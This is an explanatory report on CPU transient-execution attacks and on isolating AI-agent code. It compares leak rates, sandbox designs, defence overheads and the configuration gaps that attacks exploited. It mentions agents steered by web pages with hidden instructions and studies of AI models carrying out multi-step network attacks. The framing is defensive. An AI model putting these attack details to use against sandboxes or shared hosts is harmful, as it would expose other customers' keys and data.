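The search for secret data usually matters most, and attackers can shorten it by following the kernel's own records. Branch Target Reuse leaks 8 bytes per second, so it would need 68 years to read 16 gigabytes. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack finds the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings. It can read at most 2,400 bytes in five minutes, but it needs only about a second to read each 8-byte pointer in the kernel's list of programs.

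Errors add fairly little time, because an attacker can read the same data several times and compare the results. If a fraction *a* of the bytes are correct, all 32 bytes of a key are correct with probability *a*³². This is 66 percent for VMScape, whose accuracy SC Media gives as 98.7 percent, and 7 percent for TONTOU, whose accuracy is 92 percent. But if the errors are independent, a TONTOU attacker who reads the key five times and keeps the most frequent value of each byte gets the whole key at least 86 percent of the time, in under 30 seconds. Repetition also makes up for failed runs. VMScape succeeds in 43 percent of runs, so five independent runs have a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

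The table lists the main attacks with published rates.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Processor | Bytes per second | Accuracy or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, 2018 | Program to kernel | Intel desktop chip | 503,000 | At least 99.97% of bytes correct |
| Variant 1, 2018 | Program to kernel | Intel Haswell | 2,000 | Starts after about 4 seconds |
| Variant 2, 2018 | Guest to host kernel | Intel Haswell | 1,500 | Starts after 10 to 30 minutes |
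| Downfall, 2023 | Process to process | Intel Skylake to Tiger Lake | Under 2 | 100 of 100 AES-128 keys, 86 of 100 AES-256 keys |
| Zenbleed, 2023 | Any two programs on a core | AMD Zen 2 | At least 3,750 per core | Attacker cannot choose the data |
| iLeakage, 2023 | Web page to web page | Apple | About 2 | 64 characters in 30 seconds |
| Native BHI, 2024 | Program to kernel | Intel | At least 440 | Password hash in 1 minute |
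| Training Solo, 2025 | Guest to hypervisor | Some Intel chips | 8,500 | – |
| VMScape, 2025 | Guest to QEMU | AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 98.7% accuracy, 43% of runs |
| L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | Guest to guest | Older Intel chips, Google Cloud | About 1 | Whole key in 25 of 28 runs |
| TONTOU, 2026 | Program to kernel | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 92% accuracy, hash found in 5 of 10 runs |
| Spectre on RISC-V, 2026 | Program to kernel | Xuantie C910 | 338 | – |
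| Attack on Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | Isolate to isolate | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Up to 1.5 | 99.16% of bits correct |
| Branch Target Reuse, 2026 | Program to kernel | Recent Intel chips | 8 | Password hash in 3 to 5 minutes |

Native BHI is the version of Branch History Injection that uses code already in the kernel. IT Brew's *Linux systems running on Intel processors may be far more vulnerable* (2024) gives its leak rate as "3.5 kb/sec", which is about 440 bytes per second if "kb" means kilobits and more if it means kilobytes.

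Researchers measured most of these rates on machines they controlled, often with little else running. The two attacks on live commercial services, Google Cloud and Cloudflare Workers, are among the slowest in the table, but one leaked a web server's private key and the other a login token. Leak rate is therefore a poor guide to danger unless the attacker needs a large amount of data.

### Evidence of real attacks

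The first reports of possible attacks came soon after the disclosure in January 2018. Security companies noticed that people had uploaded many new files exploiting Spectre and Meltdown to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with antivirus programs. According to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*, these were harmless variations of the researchers' test programs.

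In February 2021 someone uploaded two more serious programs, one for Linux and one for Windows. *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (Voisin, 2021) analysed the Linux version. The program used variant 1 to read a file of the user's choice from the kernel's memory, by default the file of password hashes. It found the file by following the file system's records to the file's entry and then to the page of memory that held its contents. On a vulnerable Fedora machine it printed the hashes within a couple of minutes. No antivirus program on VirusTotal recognised it.

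The program would have failed on many machines even then. It probably relied on a gadget that Linux developers had fixed in 2018, and it stopped if the processor had SMAP, a feature that restricts the kernel's access to ordinary programs' memory. Andrew Cooper of Citrix told Voisin that SMAP kept the gadget from loading the attacker's cache line, but that a more sophisticated attack could use a different channel.

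Binary Defense, a security company, concluded that both programs appeared to come from Canvas, a commercial tool that companies use to test their defences. It warned that if researchers could obtain the exploit, criminals probably could too. Experts quoted by SecurityWeek disagreed about whether the leak increased the risk. The files show that someone had turned Spectre into a usable product by 2021, but not that anyone used it against a victim.

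Manufacturers and operators later reported no attacks either. Intel said in 2025 that it knew of no real-world use of any transient execution attack, and Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign of one at Cloudflare over three years. On 12 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) contained none of the three Transient Scheduler Attacks that affect AMD's Zen 5 chips, according to The Hacker News. Google rates those flaws as medium severity.

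The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because such attacks are hard to notice. A transient read changes no files and leaves no log entry. A thief who then uses a stolen password or key looks like its owner, and an investigator may never learn how it leaked. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all failed to notice researchers' attacks on their live services.

The lack of known victims is still some evidence against widespread use, but its strength depends on how often defenders notice an attack, which nobody knows. If they notice one attack in ten, the chance that they miss all of five attacks is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, but the chance that they miss all of 50 is only half a percent. At that rate, a few undetected thefts are quite possible, but widespread use is very unlikely. If defenders notice only one attack in a hundred, the chance that they miss all 50 rises to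 about 60 percent.

Attackers also have little reason to use transient execution attacks when easier methods work. An ordinary kernel bug can let a program change data as well as read it, usually without measuring anything. Stolen passwords and fraudulent emails do not require running code on the victim's machine. VUSec acknowledges that transient execution attacks require very advanced techniques and leak data slowly and unreliably. These attacks make most sense for a skilled attacker who shares a machine with a valuable target and has no simpler way in.

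### How much the defences slow machines down

In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured how much the defences slowed five Intel and three AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. He ran Linux with its default defences, then turned them off one at a time to find out which ones caused the slowdown. Because the results varied from run to run, he repeated each test until the average was precise enough.

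| Test | What it exercises | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench | System calls | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| Octane 2 in Firefox | JavaScript | 15 to 25%, with no clear improvement |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | A guest on a protected host | Within 3% either way |
| Emulated disk | Switches between guest and host | Median under 2% |
| Three PARSEC programs | Calculation in one process | Usually within 0.5% either way |

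System calls became faster again because newer chips no longer need the slowest software defences, such as the page-table switch against Meltdown. The individual defences did not become much faster. On older chips, a different kernel design can also reduce the slowdown. Ward, an experimental kernel built by Behrens, removed up to half of it by handling many system calls without mapping other processes' data, which allows it to skip some of the defences.

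Browsers did not benefit in the same way. About half of Firefox's slowdown came from defences against variant 1, which the newest chips still needed. Another part came from the setting that prevents speculative store bypass. In January 2022, Linux stopped turning this setting on automatically for programs like Firefox, so browsers on later kernels should run faster but with less protection.

Virtual machines showed little slowdown because they seldom switch to the host. LEBench made millions of system calls per second, while the disk test caused only tens of thousands of switches to the hypervisor. The later fixes for VMScape and Downfall can slow some programs much more.

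These figures are for the default defences, which are incomplete. On chips vulnerable to the buffer attacks of May 2019, Linux left simultaneous multithreading (SMT) on by default, although full protection required turning it off. Closing every known leak between virtual machines would mean flushing several buffers very often and stopping the other thread of each core. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, called this overhead unacceptable in realistic conditions. It argued for address space isolation, which Google later adopted.

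Randal (2023) is more pessimistic. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, she argues that the most popular defences are old ones that slow machines prohibitively and give little protection, and that each new variant will add another layer of defences. Behrens's measurements support her view that Spectre-type flaws have been much harder to fix than Meltdown-type ones, but not that the slowdown is prohibitive for most work on recent chips.

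### Turning the defences off

Some people thought from the beginning that the defences were not worthwhile. In March 2018 the security researcher Martijn Grooten wrote that for most people and organisations "the cure was going to be worse than the disease". In October 2024 Linus Torvalds, who had doubted Percival's cache attack in 2005, complained on the Linux kernel mailing list about buggy hardware and "completely theoretical attacks" that nobody had been seen to use. He wanted kernel developers to make the chip makers deal with the problem. His point about recorded use was fair, but such attacks can no longer all be called theoretical, because L1TF Reloaded stole keys on a commercial cloud in 2025.

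In June 2025 Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu, agreed with Intel to remove Spectre defences from the software that runs general-purpose calculations on Intel's graphics processors. Canonical expected some programs to run up to 20 percent faster. Both companies' security teams considered these defences unnecessary because the Linux kernel already provided protection, which stayed in place.

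Linux also has a start-up option that turns off nearly all of its defences against processor flaws, and some owners use it on machines that only they control. The case for doing so is strongest when every program comes from a trusted source. A malicious program already running under the owner's account can usually read the owner's files directly, without using Spectre. Kaspersky, which sells security software, similarly says that "the damage is already done" in attacks that assume malware on the host.

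Turning off the defences often gains less speed than the owner expects. A computer that does only scientific calculations may run no untrusted code, but it has little to gain because Behrens found almost no slowdown on such work. An older Intel server that makes many system calls, such as a company's own database machine, has more to gain. Turning off the defences is riskier on a personal laptop, because its browser runs JavaScript from untrusted websites and relies on the operating system to keep websites' processes apart. Administrators who want to keep only some defences can use newer Linux controls to select them by the boundary they protect.

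The L1TF Reloaded researchers accepted that ordinary users probably have little to fear, but said of cloud providers that "Their business model is to provide remote code execution as a service", as quoted in SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*. A low success rate is less of an obstacle in the cloud, because an attacker who rents part of a machine can keep trying until the money runs out.

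The same researchers said when presenting the attack at a hacker conference that a "lack of concern" about supposedly impractical attacks was misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*. Hertogh and colleagues note in support that their attack worked without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim. However, it needs an old processor, and VMScape, which works on newer ones, does not reach other customers' virtual machines.

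## 2023 to 2026: isolating code written by AI

Browsers and cloud companies have long run strangers' code next to other people's data. AI *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, have brought the same problem to many other companies. An agent can request its actions one at a time and read every result, or it can write a short program that performs all of them and returns only the final result. Cloudflare engineers Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that replacing separate tools with a programming interface can cut the text a model must process by 81 percent.

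Usually nobody reads AI-written programs before they run. The model may make a mistake, and a malicious user can prompt it to write harmful code. There are also a great many of these programs. Tan, Liu and Chen, engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, say they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day just to train agents. Zite, a company whose customers build business software by chatting with a model, runs millions of generated programs a day on Cloudflare.

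An agent often needs access to its user's email, files or payment service, so the keys to these accounts may be stored near the code it runs. In *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code*, Agrawal (2026) writes, "Generated code runs with whatever privileges you give it". A processor attack can read even keys that the operator never gave the program. The attacker only has to run code on the right machine, and a service for agents lets any customer run code.

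### The sandboxes compared

Start-up time matters a great deal to operators who start a new sandbox for every task. Varda and colleagues say that a container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, while an isolate takes a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes. Cloudflare sells both, but it was promoting isolates. If containers are slow to start, operators may be tempted to reuse one for several tasks, which weakens the isolation between those tasks.

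MicroVMs have narrowed this gap. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that Amazon's microVMs start running an application in less than 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 megabytes of memory each. One host can create up to 150 per second. Hyperlight, a Microsoft library for running small functions in virtual machines, starts faster because it gives the guest a fixed block of memory and no devices. Microsoft (2024) puts its start-up time at 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with under 0.03 milliseconds for a sandbox in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs ordinary containers inside virtual machines so that operators can keep their usual container tools.

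The makers of these sandboxes promise little about side channels. Containers depend on the host's Linux kernel, and *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes the kernel's defences against processor flaws as "best-effort measures", not a guarantee.

| Sandbox | Hardware shared with other customers | Processor attacks that remain | Start-up | Makers' position on side channels |
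|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Cores, caches, memory | Spectre within the process, and attacks across process boundaries | A few milliseconds | Cloudflare has added defences but does not claim full protection |
| Container | Cores, caches, memory | Program to kernel, program to program | Hundreds of milliseconds | Linux offers best effort only |
| gVisor | Cores, caches, memory | As for containers, though some are harder to carry out | A container's, plus the Sentry's | No general protection; depends on the host |
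| Firecracker | Cores, caches, memory | Guest to host, guest to guest | Under 125 milliseconds | Depends on microcode and on the host and guest kernels |
| Kata Containers | Cores, caches, memory | Guest to host, guest to guest | That of a small virtual machine, plus a container's | Threat model focuses on protecting the host |
| Hyperlight | Cores, caches, memory | Guest to host, guest to guest | 1 to 2 milliseconds | Security page does not discuss them |
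| Dedicated machine | None, only the network | Attacks between one customer's own programs | Minutes, unless it is already running | Depends on what the customer runs there |

The second column differs only for the dedicated machine. The other sandboxes differ in which software the parties share, and so in which attacks an outsider can attempt.

gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, and L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) supports them. The low-cost defence that Linux uses against L1TF stops ordinary programs, including those inside gVisor, but not a malicious guest. On the other hand, microVMs keep guests away from many bugs in the host's kernel. gVisor does this too, and it may also block some processor attacks. Training Solo and Branch Target Reuse both had to load filters into the kernel. Because the Sentry handles a confined program's system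 calls itself, the program cannot load such a filter into the host's kernel directly.

Kata's hardware boundary mitigates some side-channel attacks, such as the original Meltdown, but L1TF Reloaded and VMScape both started inside a virtual machine. The Stack, a technology news site, made the broader claim that the boundary "naturally mitigates side-channel attacks". Kata Containers' own threat model has the narrower aim of protecting the host from malicious containers. Hyperlight's security page focuses on memory access and on the functions that the host lets the guest call, which it describes as probably the largest opening for an attacker.

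Products of the same type can also differ in how well they resist ordinary kernel bugs. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products with their default settings and counted how many of 14 kernel features used in past exploits the confined code could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor, 7 for E2B, which uses Firecracker, and 11 for Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. For two other microVM products, it was 11 for microsandbox and 12 for arrakis. But a reachable feature may not be exploitable, and in a microVM it may belong to the guest's own kernel. The study did not cover side channels or services with many customers.

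### What companies use

Large companies have chosen different sandboxes for similar work. Amazon has run customers' functions in Firecracker microVMs since 2018. Google Cloud's GKE Sandbox, built on gVisor, protects the host's kernel from containers that hold untrusted code. Tencent made gVisor its default sandbox for training agents.

Cloudflare offers containers for agents that need a full Linux environment. In 2026 it also opened Dynamic Workers, a service that runs AI-written code in isolates. A program can create an isolate, give it newly generated code, and discard it after one use. The isolate usually runs on the same machine as the program that created it, and often on the same thread.

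Isolates normally limit programmers to languages the runtime supports, such as JavaScript. Varda and colleagues argue that this matters less for AI because models write JavaScript as readily as any other major language. They acknowledge that V8 has more security bugs than a typical hypervisor. Cloudflare installs V8 patches within hours and protects isolates with the sandbox and memory protection keys described earlier. These protections stop the attack that Schwarzl and colleagues used to steal a login token, but other gadgets may still exist.

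### Does a microVM add protection?

Amazon required Firecracker to protect functions on the same hardware from information disclosure and covert channels. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested whether the microVM contributed to this protection or all of it came from the host and guest settings. They ran published attack programs directly on an Intel Skylake server, then inside a microVM and between two microVMs, and switched individual defences on and off.

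One group of tests used Medusa, a form of the 2019 buffer attacks that targets data the processor combines into larger writes. With all kernel defences off, the tests ran three versions of the attack against two victim programs. Four of the six combinations leaked on the bare server, and five leaked between Firecracker microVMs. Weissman and colleagues think the additional leak likely came from the way a virtual machine translates memory addresses.

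They then tested which defences stopped the five leaks between microVMs:

| Defence | Leaks stopped by this defence alone |
|---|---|
| Turning simultaneous multithreading (SMT) off | 1 of 5 |
| Clearing buffers in the guest's kernel | 1 of 5 |
| Clearing buffers in the host's kernel | 4 of 5 |

To stop the fifth leak, the host had to clear its buffers and turn SMT off. Firecracker's advice to operators included turning SMT off but not clearing buffers. Most versions of Linux clear them by default, so an operator would usually have had this protection anyway.

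Weissman and colleagues also tested Spectre with the recommended defences enabled. Attacks through the return stack failed. Variant 1 leaked data between microVMs even when they took turns on a single thread, as they would with SMT off. Variant 2 leaked data only when the two microVMs ran on both threads of a core at once. Linux has a setting that should prevent this, but a bug disabled it in some configurations, and the researchers found the same faulty code in their kernel. An operator who followed the advice on variant 2 could therefore still have lacked part of the protection.

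Weissman and colleagues concluded that Firecracker adds negligible protection against these attacks. Amazon agreed that Firecracker depends on microcode and on secure host and guest systems. It said its own services had additional defences and were not affected, and that it planned to update its advice.

The tests made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. The researchers turned off memory address randomisation and kept old microcode because an update would have disabled TSX, which some attacks need. They attacked demonstration programs, and a customer's function might not contain a suitable gadget. The study shows that an operator cannot rely on a microVM to make up for missing defences in the host, but it does not show that a stranger could steal data from Amazon's services.

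### Firecracker's advice for hosts

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advise operators with several customers on one machine to take these precautions:

- Turn SMT off.
- Use kernel page-table isolation where the processor needs it, and turn on the defences against Spectre, speculative store bypass and L1TF.
- Turn off the merging of identical memory pages, which Flush+Reload and Flip Feng Shui exploited.
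- Use memory with Rowhammer protection and error correction.
- Stop the host from moving guests' memory to disk, or use a secure method for it.

The developers also advise operators to run each microVM under its own user account, so that an attacker who breaks out of one cannot open another's files. To protect against Rowhammer, they recommend DDR4 memory with built-in protection, but the Blacksmith attack defeated that protection, so this memory may still be vulnerable.

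### A worked case: running agents' code for many customers

Suppose a company runs agents' code for 1,000 customers, any of whom may be malicious, on its own Linux servers. The company starts a new Firecracker microVM for each job. It has to choose processor defences for the host's kernel and for the kernel inside each microVM.

Linux used to require a separate setting for each processor flaw. In July 2025 its developers documented *attack-vector controls*, which let an administrator choose the boundaries to protect while the kernel selects the defences that the processor needs. Four of the controls each cover one direction of attack, and a fifth covers attacks between the two threads of a core. According to *Attack Vector Controls* in the kernel documentation, developers will assign new flaws to these same controls, so administrators should rarely have to change their settings.

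| Direction | What could happen in this service | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | A job reads its guest kernel's memory | Keep the defences on in both kernels |
| User to user | A job reads another program in the same guest | Keep them on, and run nothing else of value in the guest |
| Guest to host | A job reads the host's kernel or the Firecracker process | Keep them on, and avoid processors vulnerable to L1TF |
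| Guest to guest | One customer's job reads another's | Keep them on, and turn SMT off |

*User to kernel.* Turning these defences off in the guest would make system calls faster, but the speed is probably not worth the risk. Each guest's kernel handles only one customer's data, but a leak can show an attacker where the kernel keeps its data, which makes it easier to exploit an ordinary bug and take control of the kernel. The attacker could then write page tables, which L1TF requires. The host needs the same defences in case an attacker breaks out of the microVM into the Firecracker process, which runs on the host as an ordinary program.

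To guard against user-to-user attacks, the company should run the program that directs the agent outside the microVM, because that program often holds the customer's keys. User-to-user defences are incomplete without user-to-kernel ones, because the kernel maps all physical memory. Linux still has separate controls for the two because, as Kaplan (2025) explains in *Documentation/x86*, kernel developers decide what code runs in the kernel but not in ordinary programs, so new defences in the kernel may reduce the risk there over time.

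Attacks from a guest on the host matter most for the company, because the host's kernel normally maps the memory of every guest. Linux lists both L1TF and VMScape as guest-to-host attacks. Its default defence against L1TF sometimes skips the cache flush, and L1TF Reloaded exploited this gap. A company that must use processors affected by L1TF should flush the cache before every entry to a guest and turn SMT off, but buying newer processors is simpler.

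To protect guests from each other, the host issues an IBPB when a core switches between guests, and it clears the processor's buffers. As with ordinary programs, this protection also requires the guest-to-host defences. Linux leaves SMT on by default. The setting `mitigations=auto,nosmt` turns it off if the processor has a flaw that makes SMT unsafe, but Firecracker's developers recommend turning it off in any case.

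Weissman and colleagues cite a loss of up to 30 percent of computing power when SMT is turned off. In the worst case, a company that needs 100 servers with SMT on would need about 143 with it off. Core scheduling would recover some of the lost computing power, but it leaves open the gap that L1TF Reloaded exploited.

The company leaves all the defences on its hosts turned on, so the new controls do not make those hosts any faster. The controls help more on machines with fewer boundaries to protect, such as a server that runs a single virtual machine and so does not need guest-to-guest defences.

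### Limiting the harm if a boundary leaks

None of these settings protects against an unreported flaw. The company should therefore also arrange its service so that a leak exposes little of value.

The best measure is to keep keys out of the sandbox. Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers support *credential injection*, in which a program outside the isolate adds the key to each outgoing request. The agent's code can then use a payment service, for example, without holding its key. The program that adds the keys should run on a different machine, as in one version of LeakLess, because an attack that crosses process or virtual machine boundaries might otherwise reach the keys. Credential injection does not prevent the code from misusing the service while it has access.

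Some secrets have to be in the sandbox, but the company can make them expire quickly. On Google's cloud, L1TF Reloaded took 14.2 hours on average to find and read a key, and a token that expires after 15 minutes would have been useless by then. However, most of that time went into finding where the host kept its data. At one byte per second, an attacker who already knows this can read a 32-byte token in about half a minute. Short-lived tokens work better if the company also moves jobs between hosts and restarts the hosts regularly, so that the attacker has to search again.

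A time limit on each job helps for the same reason. TONTOU needed about nine minutes just to find the kernel in memory, so a job that ends after one minute would not get that far, but the attacker may be able to continue in a later job on the same host. Weissman and colleagues also warn that with very short jobs, the host switches between customers more often and each job shares a core with more of them.

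The company can reserve whole cores or hosts for customers with especially valuable data. Separate cores prevent attacks through a core's own buffers and predictors, but customers still share a cache and the hypervisor. Separate hosts end that sharing too, but they cost more because one customer's idle machine cannot run another's code. For instance, the company could reserve hosts for a bank and let customers with public data share hosts.

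Patching a sandbox promptly depends on more than how soon its maker publishes a fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready on the day of disclosure, but the products built on it lagged by 0 to more than 471 days. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same default release of Firecracker for 399 days. Fixing a processor flaw may also require new microcode, a new host kernel and a new guest kernel. After the November 2026 flaws in AMD's Turin processors, Google's customers had to patch their virtual machines and then stop and start them. According to The Hacker News, customers of Cloud Run, where Google manages more of the system, did not have to do anything.

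### Keeping stolen data from leaving

Dynamic Workers let an operator block all of an isolate's internet access with one setting, or inspect and change each request. These controls can help keep stolen data from reaching someone who could use it. The attack on Cloudflare Workers used another computer as a clock. Blocking outside connections also removes that clock, although a permitted function could still reveal the time.

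However, a useful sandbox has to return a result. If the customer is the attacker, the result can carry the stolen data, since a 32-byte key can be written as 64 ordinary characters. Blocking network access cannot prevent this, but it helps when the attacker is someone else, such as the author of a malicious software library or of a web page with hidden instructions for the agent.

Such an attacker can still send data to any permitted destination. An agent allowed to post messages to a public chat room can post a key there. Varda and colleagues recommend giving the code a few narrow functions instead of filtering its web requests, because a filter would have to interpret every request. If the code only needs to read the chat room, the operator can leave out the function that posts to it.

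Code without internet access may also pass data to an internet-connected program on the same machine, through a covert channel like the one Clémentine Maurice and colleagues built on Amazon's cloud. The company can make this harder by running jobs with internet access on separate hosts from jobs without it.

### Does AI make these attacks cheaper?

AI systems are getting better at attacking computer networks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov summarise a UK AI Security Institute study in which Folkerts and colleagues tested models on multi-step attacks. The models got further when they had more computing power, and this improvement did not level off in the tests. The best run, with a limit of 100 million tokens of text, completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a company network.

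Attackers can also improve an AI agent cheaply. In another study that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, Wei and colleagues raised a hacking agent's performance on a set of security exercises by more than 40 percent, using at most $36 of computing time and no outside help.

Neither result shows whether a model can develop an attack on a processor. Automated tools have already found processor flaws without relying on a language model's judgement. Revizor, for example, discovered the first Transient Scheduler Attacks using random programs.

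AI will probably reduce some of the work. L1TF Reloaded found its gadget by reading the hypervisor's code for a few hours, and models can read code quickly. Horn's original attack worked on only one version of the host's kernel, and adapting such an attack to another version takes many small experiments. The attacker can tell whether each experiment worked by checking whether the program read the right byte, so an AI agent can repeat the trial and error without a specialist present.

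AI may shorten the search for useful data, but it cannot remove the limits on running the attack. The processor and the noise on the machine restrict the leak rate, and the attacker still has to rent time on the victim's host.

Cheaper attack development would still matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that adapting an attack to a new processor and kernel takes $100,000 of a specialist's time, and each use then costs $50. An attacker with 1,000 targets pays $150 per target, while an attacker with one target pays $100,050. If AI reduced the development cost to $1,000, the attacker with one target would pay $1,050. Attackers could then afford to target people and companies that were previously not worth the expense, even if the leak rate stayed the same. This would weaken the argument that processor attacks are rare because they require unusual expertise.
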